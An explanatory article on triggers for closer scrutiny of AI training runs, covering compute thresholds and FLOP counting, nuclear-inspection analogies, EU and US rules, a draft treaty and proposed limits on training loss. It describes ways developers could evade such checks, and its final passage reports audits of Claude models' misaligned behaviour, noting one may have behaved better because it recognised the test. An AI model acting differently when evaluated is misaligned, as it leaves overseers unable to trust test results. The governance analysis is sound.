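# Triggers for enhanced scrutiny of AI training runs: compute thresholds, unexplained compute use, missed reports and third-party reports

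## What a trigger is and what it sets off

A trigger is a signal, agreed in advance, that permits or requires an inspecting body to examine an AI developer more closely than its routine checks allow. The inspecting body may be a national regulator, an auditor or the staff of a treaty organisation. The signal may be a training run above a certain size, computing activity that a company did not report, a report that never arrived, or a tip from an employee. Enhanced scrutiny is everything the inspecting body then does beyond its routine checks, from a written question to a visit.

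Nobody can inspect everything closely, because close inspection costs money and exposes trade secrets and sometimes state secrets. A trigger is a rule for deciding when to inspect closely. Most AI triggers are still proposals for future treaties or laws, though the European Union has a few in force. The best-developed example comes from the inspection of nuclear material.

### Training, inference and chips

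A modern AI model is a large set of numbers called parameters, often hundreds of billions of them. Training is the computation that sets those numbers. The developer runs large amounts of data through the model and adjusts the parameters a little at a time to improve the outputs. After this long first stage, training continues with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts the parameters to favour whatever earned a good score. Inference is running the finished model to get an answer. Training and inference overlap, because developers use models to write training data for other models. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a study of how states could check each other's compliance, notes that this sort of inference may make up a growing part of training.

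Both activities run on specialised chips, most of them designed by the American company NVIDIA. Their work is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part. Total FLOP is the number of chips, times the operations each can perform per second, times the share of that speed achieved, times the running time in seconds. NVIDIA's H100 chip can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations per second. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, assumes that a developer achieves half that speed. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would then need 7.3 days to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴. The draft would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴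 FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

Outsiders could probably find the data centre behind a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, but perhaps not the one behind a run of 10²⁴. By the same arithmetic, finishing within ninety days would take about 13,000 H100s for the larger run and about 130 for the smaller. Scher and colleagues judge that a data centre with more than 100,000 such chips is hard to hide because of its size and power draw, and that intelligence services can probably find one with around 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 chips, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100.

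According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, only a few companies have the computing power for the most advanced models, and one manufacturer, TSMC, makes roughly 90% of the most advanced AI chips. This concentration also makes computing power easier to monitor than data and algorithms, which anyone can copy and which take up almost no space. That is the main reason so many proposed triggers depend on "compute", the field's word for computing power and its use.

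A satellite photograph can show a data centre, but not whether its chips are training a new model or serving customers with an old one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that a site's size is also an unreliable guide, because better algorithms get more capability out of the same compute and distributed training lets a developer combine several small sites into one large run. An inspecting body therefore starts from declarations, meaning what developers and data centre operators tell it about their chips, runs and models. Baker and colleagues split the remaining work into checking that the declared uses are true and checking that there are no undeclared uses in known or hidden data centres.

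### Routine and special inspections

The vocabulary of inspection comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. The central text is the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), better known as INFCIRC/153, the template for its agreements with states that have renounced nuclear weapons.

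Paragraph 72 allows the agency to make routine inspections. Inspectors compare a state's reports with its records, verify the location and amount of declared material, and look into the causes of any shortfall in the books. The template limits a reactor to 50 person-days of routine inspection a year and a site with very little material to one visit. Inspectors normally give a day's or a week's notice and may go only to agreed points in the plant.

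Paragraph 73 allows the agency to make special inspections on either of two grounds. The first is to verify a special report, which a state must file without delay when an incident suggests that it may have lost nuclear material. The second is that the agency considers its information, including the state's explanations and the results of routine inspections, "not adequate for the Agency to fulfil its responsibilities". An inspection is special if it exceeds the routine quota or gives the agency access to information or places that other inspections cannot.

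Before a special inspection, paragraph 77 requires the state and the agency to consult at once, and the agency then obtains the additional access "in agreement with the State". If they disagree, the agreement's dispute procedure applies, with a separate provision for urgent cases. Heinonen (2010), in *The Case for an Immediate IAEA Special Inspection in Syria*, complained that the agency was reluctant to use the power.

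The form of the test in paragraph 73 matters most for AI. The test depends on what the inspectors know, and it is met if they cannot tell whether anything is missing, so they do not have to show that something is.

Applying the test to an AI developer requires deciding what the information must account for. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company keep a database of every workload it runs, recording the chip-hours used, the type of work, the model and the data. Suppose a company has 1,000 H100s. Over ninety days they offer 2.16 million chip-hours, and the database accounts for 1.7 million. The company explains that the chips were idle the rest of the time. If power readings support this, the information is adequate and the matter closes. If the chips drew full power, or if nobody kept readings, the information is inadequate because the inspecting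 body does not know what the chips did for the other 460,000 chip-hours, even though the explanation may be a broken logging program. On the assumptions in Scher and colleagues' draft, those chip-hours amount to about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than the draft would allow for an entire training run.

Other gaps would also meet the test. A new model might go on sale without a declared training run to account for it, or an inspector might re-run a logged workload and get a different result. An operator might be unable to explain why chips declared for inference are linked by the fast network connections that training needs but inference mostly does not.

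Every trigger based on compute has a problem that nuclear safeguards do not, because chip-hours cannot be recounted after they are used. When a plant's uranium records do not balance, the IAEA can have the plant count its stock again. Baker and colleagues describe this as slow and costly, but it does settle the question. For compute, the inspecting body has only the logs and sensor readings made at the time, or a re-run of the work that the developer says it did. If those records do not exist when the trigger fires, even an inspector in the data centre may learn little about past use.

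### The steps of scrutiny

The mildest response a trigger can set off is a request for clarification. Baker and colleagues put such requests first when they discuss what to do with ambiguous findings, and they point to the standing consultative commissions through which parties to arms control treaties clear up misunderstandings. Many alarms would presumably end at this step.

The next step is a binding request for information, which the developer must answer or face a penalty. The inspecting body can then audit documents and logs, reading the training records, power data and internal reports itself instead of relying on the developer's summary. After that, it can test the model to find out what it can do or whether it matches what the developer declared. The last step is on-site access, in which inspectors enter offices or data centres, examine the chips and cabling, and speak to staff.

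The order is only approximate, since a test that returns a bare yes or no may expose less than an audit of research logs. Within any step, the inspecting body can also work harder without becoming more intrusive, for instance by sampling more workloads or interviewing more employees at the suspect site. Baker and colleagues call this a focused investigation. They also list precautionary pauses, in which the operator switches off some or all of its chips, and partial penalties, but these are responses to a suspected violation, not ways to investigate it.

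European law contains most of these steps. According to *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026), Articles 91 to 93 of the EU's AI Act let the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for general-purpose models, request documents and information, conduct evaluations and require measures. The authorities that police AI systems on the European market can go further. Their powers include full access to documentation and datasets, access to source code under certain conditions, and unannounced inspections of business premises, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026). The Act also has a trigger in the strict sense, the qualified alert, which a panel of independent scientists may issue if it has grounds to think that a model poses a specific danger to the EU as a whole. *The Law of Stop* (2026) describes how the alert may prompt an evaluation by the AI Office and a request for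 access to the model.

Few other places have anything comparable. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counted 136 provisions on evaluating or verifying AI models, in sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions. Only six are binding law, and only two of those, one in the EU's AI Act and one in South Korea's, require anything of the company that built the model. Elsewhere, developers usually evaluate their own models, and a trigger would set off no binding step.

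### False alarms and undetected violations

A trigger can produce a false alarm, firing when nobody has broken a rule, or leave a violation undetected. Nuclear inspectors treat both errors as probabilities. In its *Safeguards Glossary*, the IAEA uses α for the chance of a false alarm and β for the chance of missing a real diversion. It generally sets α in advance at a small value, such as 1%, so that inspectors don't spend time on meaningless discrepancies.

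Moving the threshold reduces one of the two errors but increases the other. Suppose an inspecting body can estimate a data centre's monthly compute use to within about 5%. If it asks questions whenever its estimate differs from the declaration by more than 2%, it will bother honest operators month after month. If it waits for a gap of 10%, it will hardly ever bother an honest operator, but a dishonest one can divert 4% or 5% of its chips and stay under the threshold. Nuclear inspectors call this tactic "diversion into MUF", which means hiding a theft within the "material unaccounted for" that measurement error leaves in any large plant. Better or more numerous measurements can reduce both errors, but whether they are possible in AI data centres is a hard question.

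The tolerable number of false alarms depends on what an alarm sets off. A trigger that leads to an email can produce more false alarms than one that sends inspectors into a building. The IAEA applies the same reasoning to its cameras and seals. A broken seal does not necessarily mean that someone has removed material, so inspectors measure the material before drawing a conclusion.

These definitions fit compute thresholds poorly, because a developer that crosses one has usually broken no rule. A threshold's errors are better described as the harmless runs above it and the dangerous runs below it.

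### Four properties of a trigger

A trigger can be judged by four properties: its errors, how early it fires, how much it exposes, and who can set it off.

Triggers can come before, during or after a training run. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a scheme in which a developer gives notice before training a highly capable model, and the company renting out the chips checks that notice before granting access to them. An anomaly in compute use can appear only once the chips are running, and an employee may come forward after the model is finished. Frequent checks shorten the delay, but Baker and colleagues estimate that making a check several times faster costs about as many times more.

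Exposure, or how much a check reveals, is the property governments and companies tend to fight over. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, call this the transparency-security tradeoff, since the openness that proves compliance may also make a state less secure. The amount of information that leaves the site matters. Baker and colleagues point out that a compliance test can report a single yes or no. A few kilobytes might be enough to give away an algorithm, while copying a whole model takes closer to terabytes.

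Triggers also differ in who decides to act on them. The IAEA can start the process for a special inspection on its own judgement. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, a state with credible information about dangerous activity could request a "challenge inspection" of a suspected site. An Executive Council would have to call the inspection by consensus, and the host would then have to open the site within 24 hours. The council's initial members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of itself. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari want compute anomalies to set off some triggers automatically, because states have historically hesitated to accuse a violator with a powerful patron.

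### The main positions

People who accept all of this still disagree about which signal should do the work.

Supporters of a compute threshold want extra scrutiny for every training run above a fixed number of FLOP, because a developer can count operations before the model exists. Others would base the threshold on what a model can do, its training loss (a measure of its prediction errors) or the size of its developer. For example, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues) calls for thresholds for the point at which automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. Some would also treat unexplained compute use as a trigger. They want companies to report regularly how they use their chips and let outside auditors check, as *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes, and they would investigate any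 gap that measurement error cannot explain. Others would act on missed reports, whether a company misses a filing date or a chip stops sending its attestation report, a signed message stating what it is, where it is or what it is running. Still others argue that a large violation needs many people, and that a credible report from one of them, or from another state, should be enough to open an inquiry.

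Two other groups doubt that scrutiny should depend so heavily on triggers. One would keep inspectors at the largest sites all the time, so that nobody has to wait for a signal. The other opposes compulsory inspection and prefers voluntary reviews, because it fears leaks, cost and abuse of official power.

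## The case for a compute threshold

A developer commits most of the money for a large model before it knows what the model will be able to do. Before training, it reserves thousands of chips for months, fixes the number of parameters and gathers the data. A regulator who wants to assess the model early has only this plan to work from. Supporters of a compute threshold think the plan is enough, because it determines roughly how many operations the run will take.

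*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case for a compute threshold. The study, written for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, does not represent the Commission's position. Its argument starts with scaling laws: a language model's errors in predicting the next word fall smoothly as developers train it with more compute, so a company that uses much less compute to stay below the threshold usually ends up with a weaker model. Compute is also expensive. The study cites a 2024 estimate that 10²⁵ FLOP cost about $7 million, so most university groups and start-ups train well below that level and would have nothing to file. An outsider can also check the amount of compute against the chips used and their running time, without seeing the model or its data.

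Proponents of a compute threshold want it to pick out the ten or twenty most advanced models so that a regulator with a small staff knows where to begin, and they do not claim that compute measures danger.

Scher and colleagues, whose draft treaty would ban large training runs, accept FLOP thresholds more reluctantly. They would prefer to base limits on the finished system's capabilities, but nobody can confidently predict those before training.

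### Two ways to count

The first method uses the hardware, multiplying chips, peak speed, utilisation (the share of that speed achieved) and time. Suppose a company uses 10,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, about the speed of an H100 working with 16-bit numbers, and runs them for 90 days at 40% utilisation:

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The run's total compute is three times the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ operations and less than a third of California's threshold of 10²⁶. The run passes the EU's threshold on day 29. At the same pace, it would need about 290 days to reach California's.

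Utilisation is the factor an outsider is least likely to know. Erben and colleagues give a usual range of 20% to 60% for language models, which would put this run between 1.6 × 10²⁵ and 4.7 × 10²⁵. Even if the chips ran at full speed for the whole 90 days, which never happens, the total would be 7.8 × 10²⁵. Someone who knew only the number and type of chips, the number format and the dates could therefore tell that the run falls between the two thresholds.

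The number format affects the count because chips work roughly twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. With 8-bit numbers, the same chips running for the same 90 days could count as 6.2 × 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count every operation equally, whatever its precision. Scher and colleagues' draft uses the higher of the raw count and its 16-bit equivalent.

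The other method needs no hardware data. For each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data, a language model performs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many again. That makes six operations per parameter per token, so:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 13 trillion tokens takes about 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations, the same as the 90-day run. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those count. The formula leaves out some smaller computations, but for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B it gives 3.8 × 10²⁵, about 6% below the 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a detailed calculation.

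Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models whose developers had published enough detail, and found that the estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. Earlier work found differences of up to a factor of two. The estimates are accurate enough to distinguish a run of 3 × 10²⁵ from one of 10²⁶, but not to determine whether a run close to a threshold is above or below it. The Commission accepts estimates that the developer believes are accurate to within 30%, so a company could honestly report 9.5 × 10²⁴ for a run that took 1.2 × 10²⁵.

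### What the count includes

Both formulas need a rule for which computation counts toward a model's total, and the choice of rule can change that total by a factor of ten or more.

The compute total for a training run can depend heavily on the counting rule, as it does for AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. Erben and colleagues estimate that the search behind each move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP and the training on that move about 10¹¹. A regulator who counted only the training would miss more than 99% of the compute. Reinforcement learning for language models also involves producing attempts and then training on them. Erben and colleagues would count the compute used to produce the attempts, because the attempts depend on the model's current state and would be of little use for training another model. The Commission's general rule, that developers should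 count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, seems to imply the same.

Erben and colleagues disagree with the European Commission about whether to count the compute used to generate synthetic data, meaning training text that another model has written. Erben and colleagues would mostly leave it out, because a developer can store such data and reuse it for other models, and nobody can reliably tell from a dataset which model wrote it. But the preamble to the EU's AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the things to count, so the Commission includes the compute used to generate any data that is not publicly accessible, including samples the developer discarded. If a company generates 100 answers and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts.

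The Commission treats fine-tuning differently depending on who does it. Further training by the original developer counts toward the same model's total compute, even after release. A model that starts at 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP can therefore cross the threshold months later. Another company that modifies the model takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the 90-day run that would be about 10²⁵ FLOP, and the Commission concedes that few modifications are that large.

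Developers can also combine models, for example by joining ten that were each trained with 10²⁵ FLOP into one larger system. The Commission's rule adds up the compute used to train the combined parameters, which gives 10²⁶ FLOP. Erben and colleagues would by default count only the compute of the largest model, because combining models tends to pool their existing abilities. They admit that a company could use this default to hide compute.

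The Commission does not count the compute used for failed experiments, safety tests or training the separate reward models that score answers during reinforcement learning. It also does not count the training of a "parent" model in distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. Each exclusion has a reason, but the one for distillation leaves a large loophole. A company could train a parent with 10²⁶ FLOP, keep it in-house and sell a small model that falls below every threshold in force. However, *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the AI Act can still apply to a model its developer never releases, so the parent may be covered.

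### The lines in law

| Rule | Line in FLOP | What crossing it sets off | The 3.1 × 10²⁵ run |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Notice to the Commission, then risk assessment, testing and incident reports | Covered |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶, with further duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Published reports and incident reports | Not covered |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 10²⁶ and $500 million in annual revenue | Published safety framework and incident reports | Not covered |
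| US Executive Order 14110, until January 2025 | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models of mainly biological sequence data | Reports to the federal government | Not covered |
| Draft treaty of Scher and colleagues | 10²² | Approval by inspectors on site | Prohibited |
| The same draft | 10²⁴ | Prohibition | Prohibited |

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The developer must notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The Commission expects companies to estimate total training compute before the main training run begins, so the company with 10,000 chips would have to send its notice around the start of training, weeks before day 29. The notice gives the FLOP estimate to two significant figures and explains the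 method.

The developer may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, for instance by forecasting poor benchmark results. It bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It cannot cite safeguards in its argument, because the Commission treats them as ways to manage a risk that the model still has. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the scientific panel. Erben and colleagues rely on this power when they argue that the threshold need not be perfect.

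A developer whose model crosses the EU's compute threshold must test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act also allows the AI Office to evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, but only if the model belongs to the systemic-risk class. Crossing the threshold therefore permits enhanced scrutiny by the office but does not require it.

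The Commission could not enforce any of this until 2 August 2026. Since then, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026), it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), it began by sending requests for information to more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, in late August, and by October was reviewing their answers on safety and security. It did not name the companies, and a request does not imply that a company broke a rule.

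California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) came into force in January 2026. Its threshold of 10²⁶ operations includes compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and the law applies as soon as a company starts a run that it intends to take past the threshold. Every covered developer must publish a report when it releases the model and must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and regularly send the state summaries of its assessments of the risks from internal use of its models. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

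The statute does not provide for visits to offices or data centres. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes an approach in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check the claims. According to the report, SB 53 inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, with amendments that moved it close to California's law. The state legislature's original version had a test based on a company's spending on compute instead of its revenue. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them.

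The US federal government had a compute threshold before any of these laws took effect. In October 2023 President Biden issued Executive Order 14110, which required companies to report any run above 10²⁶ FLOP, along with their security measures and safety test results. Companies also had to report any computing cluster able to perform 10²⁰ operations per second. At full speed such a cluster would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in less than twelve days, so the government would learn which companies could cross the threshold as well as which planned to. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

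### A line that stops a run

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty sets a compute threshold of 10²² FLOP for training runs. Before starting a run above it, a state must report the run to the treaty's technical body and give the body's staff supervised access to all the training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the training site then check that the code uses only methods from an approved list. Both sides must approve the run in writing, and either can refuse. During training, the technical body can ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities.

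The draft prohibits training above 10²⁴ FLOP, though the technical body may grant exceptions for uses such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles. It limits further training of models from before the treaty to 10²³ FLOP. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models that had already passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, many of them free for anyone to download. A treaty could not recall the downloaded models, but limiting further training could stop people from improving them much.

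The company with 10,000 chips would cross the monitoring threshold after 42 minutes and the prohibition threshold after just under three days. The draft can set such low thresholds because it requires states to place every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s in a declared and monitored facility, rather than relying on developers to report themselves. A hobbyist with a few chips could work undisturbed outside those facilities.

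Scher and colleagues chose a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP because they expect models below it to be harmless with current algorithms, and because it leaves a margin for better algorithms. They call their numbers guesses. They cite as a precedent the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. They also note that using a number avoids disputes over the meaning of words.

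### Runs just below the line, and lines that age

Any threshold gives developers a reason to stop just below it. If the company with 10,000 chips stopped after 28 days, its model would come in at 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP and it would not have to notify the Commission. But it would give up more than two-thirds of its planned compute, which is a lot to lose to avoid some reports, at least for a company that wants to lead the field. The temptation is stronger for a run planned at 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, where a small cut or a generous reading of the 30% margin would be enough to avoid notification. Erben and colleagues also expect developers to favour methods that get more capability out of each counted operation, or methods that the counting rules leave out, and think they may neglect promising ones that use a lot of compute. They argue this from incentives and offer no data.

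A fixed compute threshold also becomes outdated. As algorithms improve, developers need less compute to reach a given capability, which is a reason to lower the threshold. DeepSeek-V3 had already come close to the leading models with less than a third of the EU's threshold. But the largest runs are also growing, so a fixed threshold covers more models every year, many of them no longer remarkable, which is a reason to raise it. The right direction depends on the threshold's purpose. A threshold meant to mark a fixed level of danger must fall as algorithms improve, while one meant to pick out the most advanced models of the moment must rise with the largest runs.

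Erben and colleagues choose the second purpose and recommend that the EU raise its threshold to 10²⁶. They worry that the AI Office's staff might face hundreds of models above 10²⁵. Their projections for three dates between August 2025 and August 2026 run from 25 to 2,007 models, a range too wide for planning staff levels. They also propose reviewing the threshold twice a year. Because training compute was growing four- to five-fold annually, each threshold would have to allow for compute roughly doubling before the next review. They also discuss tying the threshold to the largest known run, for example at a tenth of its size. This threshold would adjust automatically, but developers could not plan around it, and the leading companies could influence it by choosing what to disclose.

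Erben and colleagues accept that the threshold they chose will miss small models with dangerous abilities, which regulators must find by other means. They also say the method would fail entirely if companies stopped training larger base models and instead improved existing ones through further training that uses little compute. They saw no sign of this in 2025.

In a 2024 critique of compute thresholds, AI researcher Sara Hooker objected that neither the EU's 10²⁵ nor the American 10²⁶ had a clear scientific justification. Erben and colleagues largely agree about the original numbers. They argue that a regulator can justify a threshold by the number of models it wants to examine. That is a sound administrative reason, but a threshold set this way reflects the regulator's workload as much as risk.

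The European Commission can adjust the EU's threshold or add benchmarks through delegated acts, which are secondary rules that do not require a new law, although its 2025 guidelines still used 10²⁵. Scher and colleagues' draft would allow faster changes. The head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately if delay posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it.

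### Checking a declared number

Under every compute threshold in force, the developer makes the first report. Erben and colleagues write that a company can cheat by understating the size of a run it declares or by not declaring the run at all.

To guard against understatement, Erben and colleagues would make developers report both the hardware estimate and the parameter estimate, and use the geometric mean of the two (the square root of their product) to decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. The Commission's guidelines ask for only one estimate, by any method the developer chooses. With two, a regulator could look for contradictions, and could add a third estimate from the electricity the run consumed. Under their proposal, a gap of more than a factor of ten would be evidence of a breach. That is a loose test, since the EU's and California's thresholds differ by a factor of ten.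 A company that understated its running time could also avoid a gap by understating its training data to match. Erben and colleagues concede that the method cannot detect fraud, since every input comes from the developer.

Cloud companies can supply independent evidence. To bill a customer, a cloud company must know how many chips the customer rented, how they were connected and for how long. Tens of thousands of chips on a fast network for three months would suggest a large training run, and the number of chips times the rental period would give an upper limit on its size. Erben and colleagues think this is technically feasible because cloud companies already collect much of the data. Getting the data legally is harder. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the Commission would need cooperation from other governments, especially the United States, or would have to ask developers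 to volunteer their cloud records. A developer could also split a run among several cloud companies, and some developers own their data centres, so the records would come from the developer itself.

To find undeclared runs, regulators need a list of who could carry one out. Erben and colleagues suggest that cloud companies identify their largest customers, much as banks must under money-laundering rules. They also suggest that regulators keep a map of large clusters, built from public announcements, chip sales and, as a last resort, satellite images and intelligence. This is feasible for now because few organisations own enough chips. The map would show only who could train a large model, so regulators would still have to find out whether they had done so.

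Their remaining check is to estimate training compute from the finished model's test scores. Compute predicts combined performance across many tests fairly well, so a regulator can use those scores to make a rough estimate. A model that performs far better than its declared compute would suggest deserves a closer look. The check doesn't require the developer to reveal any secrets, and it works for undeclared models as well as declared ones. But a better algorithm produces the same anomaly as a false compute declaration, so the faster algorithms improve, the more often honest developers will have to explain their results.

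## The case for triggering on capability, training loss or the size of the developer

Any FLOP threshold becomes outdated as algorithms improve, so some people who want a threshold would instead base it on how well a model predicts text, how well it does on tests of dangerous skills, or how much its developer earns or spends.

### Training loss and perplexity

During pretraining, the long first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a text. It assigns a probability to every possible token at each position, and the loss there is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0.11 if that probability was 90% and 2.30 if it was 10%. Developers average the loss over text kept out of the training data. Perplexity is e raised to the power of this average. An average loss of 0.69 gives a perplexity of 2, which means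 the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely tokens. Lower loss and perplexity mean better predictions.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed common limits on this measure in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* in November 2026. Developers would commit not to take a model past an agreed value until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of reading the reasoning a model writes down before it answers. Further limits would follow. He also wants shared rules to be in place by the time anyone first uses the next models, both for evaluating those models and for trying to break their safety cases, the arguments that a model is safe to use.

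Pachocki's main argument is that loss has tracked general ability through many generations of models, while tests of particular skills repeatedly became outdated. GPT-4 largely saturated the benchmarks used for GPT-2 and GPT-3. Over the same years, nobody could predict which skill would appear at which loss. OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics at a loss of about 0.76, measured on the company's own code, but nobody could have inferred that ability from the loss alone. A regulator who tests only for known dangers would miss a new one, whereas a falling loss is at least a sign that new abilities are likely.

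Loss also reflects improvements in algorithms, which a count of operations does not. In the newsletter thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz included a reaction to the proposal from an employee of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, who writes as Tenobrus. Speaking in a personal capacity, Tenobrus doubted that perplexity was exactly the right measure but thought it much better than compute alone, because efficiency gains seem to drive much of the recent acceleration. Pachocki expects this to matter more soon, because as early as 2027 AI systems might find better pretraining methods faster than research on alignment and monitoring could keep up.

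Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.70 and 0.68, but does not propose a value for the first limit. OpenAI may soon reach that range. Its strongest internal model had reached 0.732 in November, down from 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Another drop of that size would bring the loss to 0.703, just above the range. When OpenAI's chief executive and president called for limits again on 30 November, a columnist pointed out in Infobae's *Otra vez la burra al trigo* (2026) that they had set no number, deadline or arbiter and had given governments no role.

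A limit that companies agree among themselves also carries a legal risk. In September, four paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an agreement to slow down, saying it would hold back the products they pay for. A limit set by law would avoid that complaint because it would not require an agreement between the companies.

Comparing loss between companies is harder than comparing FLOP. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000-byte file equally well, with a total loss of 200 nats. One company's software cuts the file into 250 tokens and the other's into 200, so the first model has a loss of 0.8 per token and the second a loss of 1.0. A limit of 0.9 would stop the first and let the second through. Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman suggests measuring loss in bits per byte instead, which gives about 0.29 for both models.

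The companies would still need to measure loss on the same text. Microsoft could report 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's scale because the model uses the same tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens) and OpenAI let Microsoft use OpenAI's evaluation set. A limit on loss would discourage companies from training on a shared test set, which they are usually tempted to do, because this would lower their measured loss and bring them to the limit sooner.

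Part of any text is unpredictable, so loss can only go so low, and nobody knows where that floor is. Pachocki expects that as models approach it, smaller improvements in loss will correspond to larger gains in ability. Evenly spaced limits on loss would then permit larger and larger jumps in ability.

### Anthropic's objections to a loss limit

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with the company's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) shares Pachocki's aim of avoiding recursive self-improvement (AI systems building ever better successors) without human oversight. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

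Pretraining loss does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning, which can make a finished model far more capable. According to the figures in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), a limit on loss alone would have stopped OpenAI's GPT-4.5 before o3, which was more capable but had a higher loss. A low loss guarantees only a minimum level of ability. Pachocki had already conceded that chain-of-thought reasoning drastically improves ability without lowering loss, and proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements". Kaplan's objection therefore counts more against a limit on loss alone than against Pachocki's full proposal.

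A developer could also deliberately make its training loss worse. Near the end of pretraining, developers normally make smaller adjustments to the parameters, which lowers the loss. According to 机器之心's account of Kaplan's argument, a developer could change that schedule, add a second training objective, or let the format of the evaluation text drift away from that of the training data. Reinforcement learning would still bring the finished model to full strength. Customers do not pay for a low pretraining loss, so the developer would lose almost nothing. To look weak on tests of the finished model, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie, and auditors are more likely to catch a lie. An inspector who could read the training code might also spot the changes to pretraining, but most of them have innocent uses, so intent would be hard to prove.

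Kaplan also objects that a cap on pretraining could make training more dangerous. A company at the cap could take a smaller base model and put it through heavier reinforcement learning, or slip ordinary next-token prediction into the later stage. In reinforcement learning, a mistake in the scoring teaches the model the wrong behaviour. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which are practice tasks with automatic scoring. Kaplan links some recently reported alignment incidents to faulty environments.

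The evidence comes from four Claude models that went through the same round of later training. Automated audits scored their misaligned behaviour, where lower is better. The scores fell as the base models grew, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 also scored highest for awareness of being evaluated and may have behaved better because it recognised the test. The comparison also does not measure the danger Kaplan describes, which is what heavier reinforcement learning does to a small model, because it varies the base model and keeps the later training much the same.

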